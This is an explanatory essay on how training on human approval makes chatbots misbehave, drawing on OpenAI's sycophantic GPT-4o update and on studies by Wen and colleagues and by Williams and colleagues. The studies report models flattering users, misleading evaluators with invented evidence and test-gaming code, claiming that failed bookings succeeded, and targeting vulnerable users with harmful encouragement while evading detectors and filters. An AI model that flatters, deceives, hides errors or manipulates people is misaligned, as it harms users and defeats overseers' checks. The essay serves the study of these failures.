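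Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Suppose, for example, that the existing signals score a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and that two changes to training each shift the difference 2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 1 point after either change alone, but after both the flattering answer leads by 1 point, so training reinforces flattery.

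OpenAI states as fact that the update combined several changes, including the added thumbs signal, and that the resulting model was more sycophantic. It is less certain about the cause. It "believes" that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

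OpenAI gave a simpler explanation in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. Three days later, it described them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not explain the difference.

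Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use. In the trial, OpenAI therefore judged the model partly by the kind of approval it had been trained to get, which is the weakness that Casper and colleagues warn about.

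Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a release over problems such as deception even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional test phase for interested users. It had promised in its first account to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose between personalities. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would remove thumbs ratings from training. Long-term satisfaction is harder to train on than thumbs ratings, because someone unhappy with a chatbot after three months can't easily say which of its answers were to blame.

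### What one deployed case can prove

The episode shows that a chatbot can please the people who try it and still behave in a way that its maker rejects within days. Ordinary use can also reveal a fault that testing missed. OpenAI recognised this one after two days of monitoring that included user feedback.

It does not prove that thumbs ratings caused the fault. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and compare the results, then repeat this for each of the other changes. OpenAI's two accounts don't include these comparisons, the weight of the new signal, or measurements of sycophancy before and after the update.

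A single case can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and describes this kind of failure in only one. But its release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the company could have missed milder shifts in the others.

People can also disagree about whose goal the model missed. OpenAI judged the update against its own Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, while the users in the trial approved of the update. A thumbs-up on the first day can't show whether they would still have enjoyed the flattery after a month.

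### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that compared the same model before and after RLHF on reading comprehension and programming questions with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements.

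The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

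| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

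RLHF made the evaluators approve more answers but barely increased the number of correct ones. In the first setup, the evaluators' error rate after training was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions.

The trained reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed on other inputs.

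The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because a model that earns full marks for passing two easy tests gets no extra reward for handling difficult cases. Wen and colleagues defend this scoring rule by showing that it matched evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as evaluators matched one another (0.63). The Chatbot Arena result is harder to attribute to the design, because user votes are a widely accepted source of human feedback and the researchers did not choose them to reward misleading arguments.

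The error rates also depend on the time limits, and evaluators given an hour per question might have caught many more mistakes. The models were small by current standards, with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the effect may be a different size in larger models.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. Success at detecting planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find misleading behaviour that ordinary training produces.

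### Learning which users to mislead

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were trying to find the right answer, but users who rate a chatbot may be rating how it made them feel. Some may even reward it for encouraging something that harms them. Williams and colleagues tested the consequences with simulated users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the software collected new conversations, selected those with the highest and lowest ratings, and trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

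In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, the booking tool failed, and only the chatbot could see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the failure. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded, to suggest the trip was a bad idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. This behaviour closely resembles that of the agent in Lang and colleagues' theory, which learns to hide error messages. In other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft, to leave out the risks of harmful activities, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

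At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly.

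Suppose each reply earns 1 point from a user who likes it and −1 from one who doesn't. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96 points, because 98 users in 100 like it. Encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Encouraging only the two vulnerable users in every 100, and giving the rest sound advice, earns 1.00, the best possible score. A trial that measured average approval would therefore show a small improvement over giving everyone sound advice. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

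The researchers designed how these users behaved. A language model wrote the vulnerable users' background descriptions, which hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and real people may give fainter clues. Williams and colleagues also concede that another of their settings, in which users enjoy a harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist and the chatbot can recognise them, but it can't show how many real users would do so.

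The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation, likely because the filter removed only the manipulation it could detect and training still rewarded the rest.

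The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When the trained chatbots were allowed to reason in private before replying, their reasoning was often heavily distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded, so reading it would be an unreliable safeguard.

The white lines worked in 2017 because the evaluators wanted a real grasp and couldn't see that they weren't getting one. Showing users the booking tool's error message would similarly remove the advantage of lying about the error. But a user who likes being encouraged to drink can already read the whole reply, so showing her more of what the chatbot did would not necessarily change her rating.
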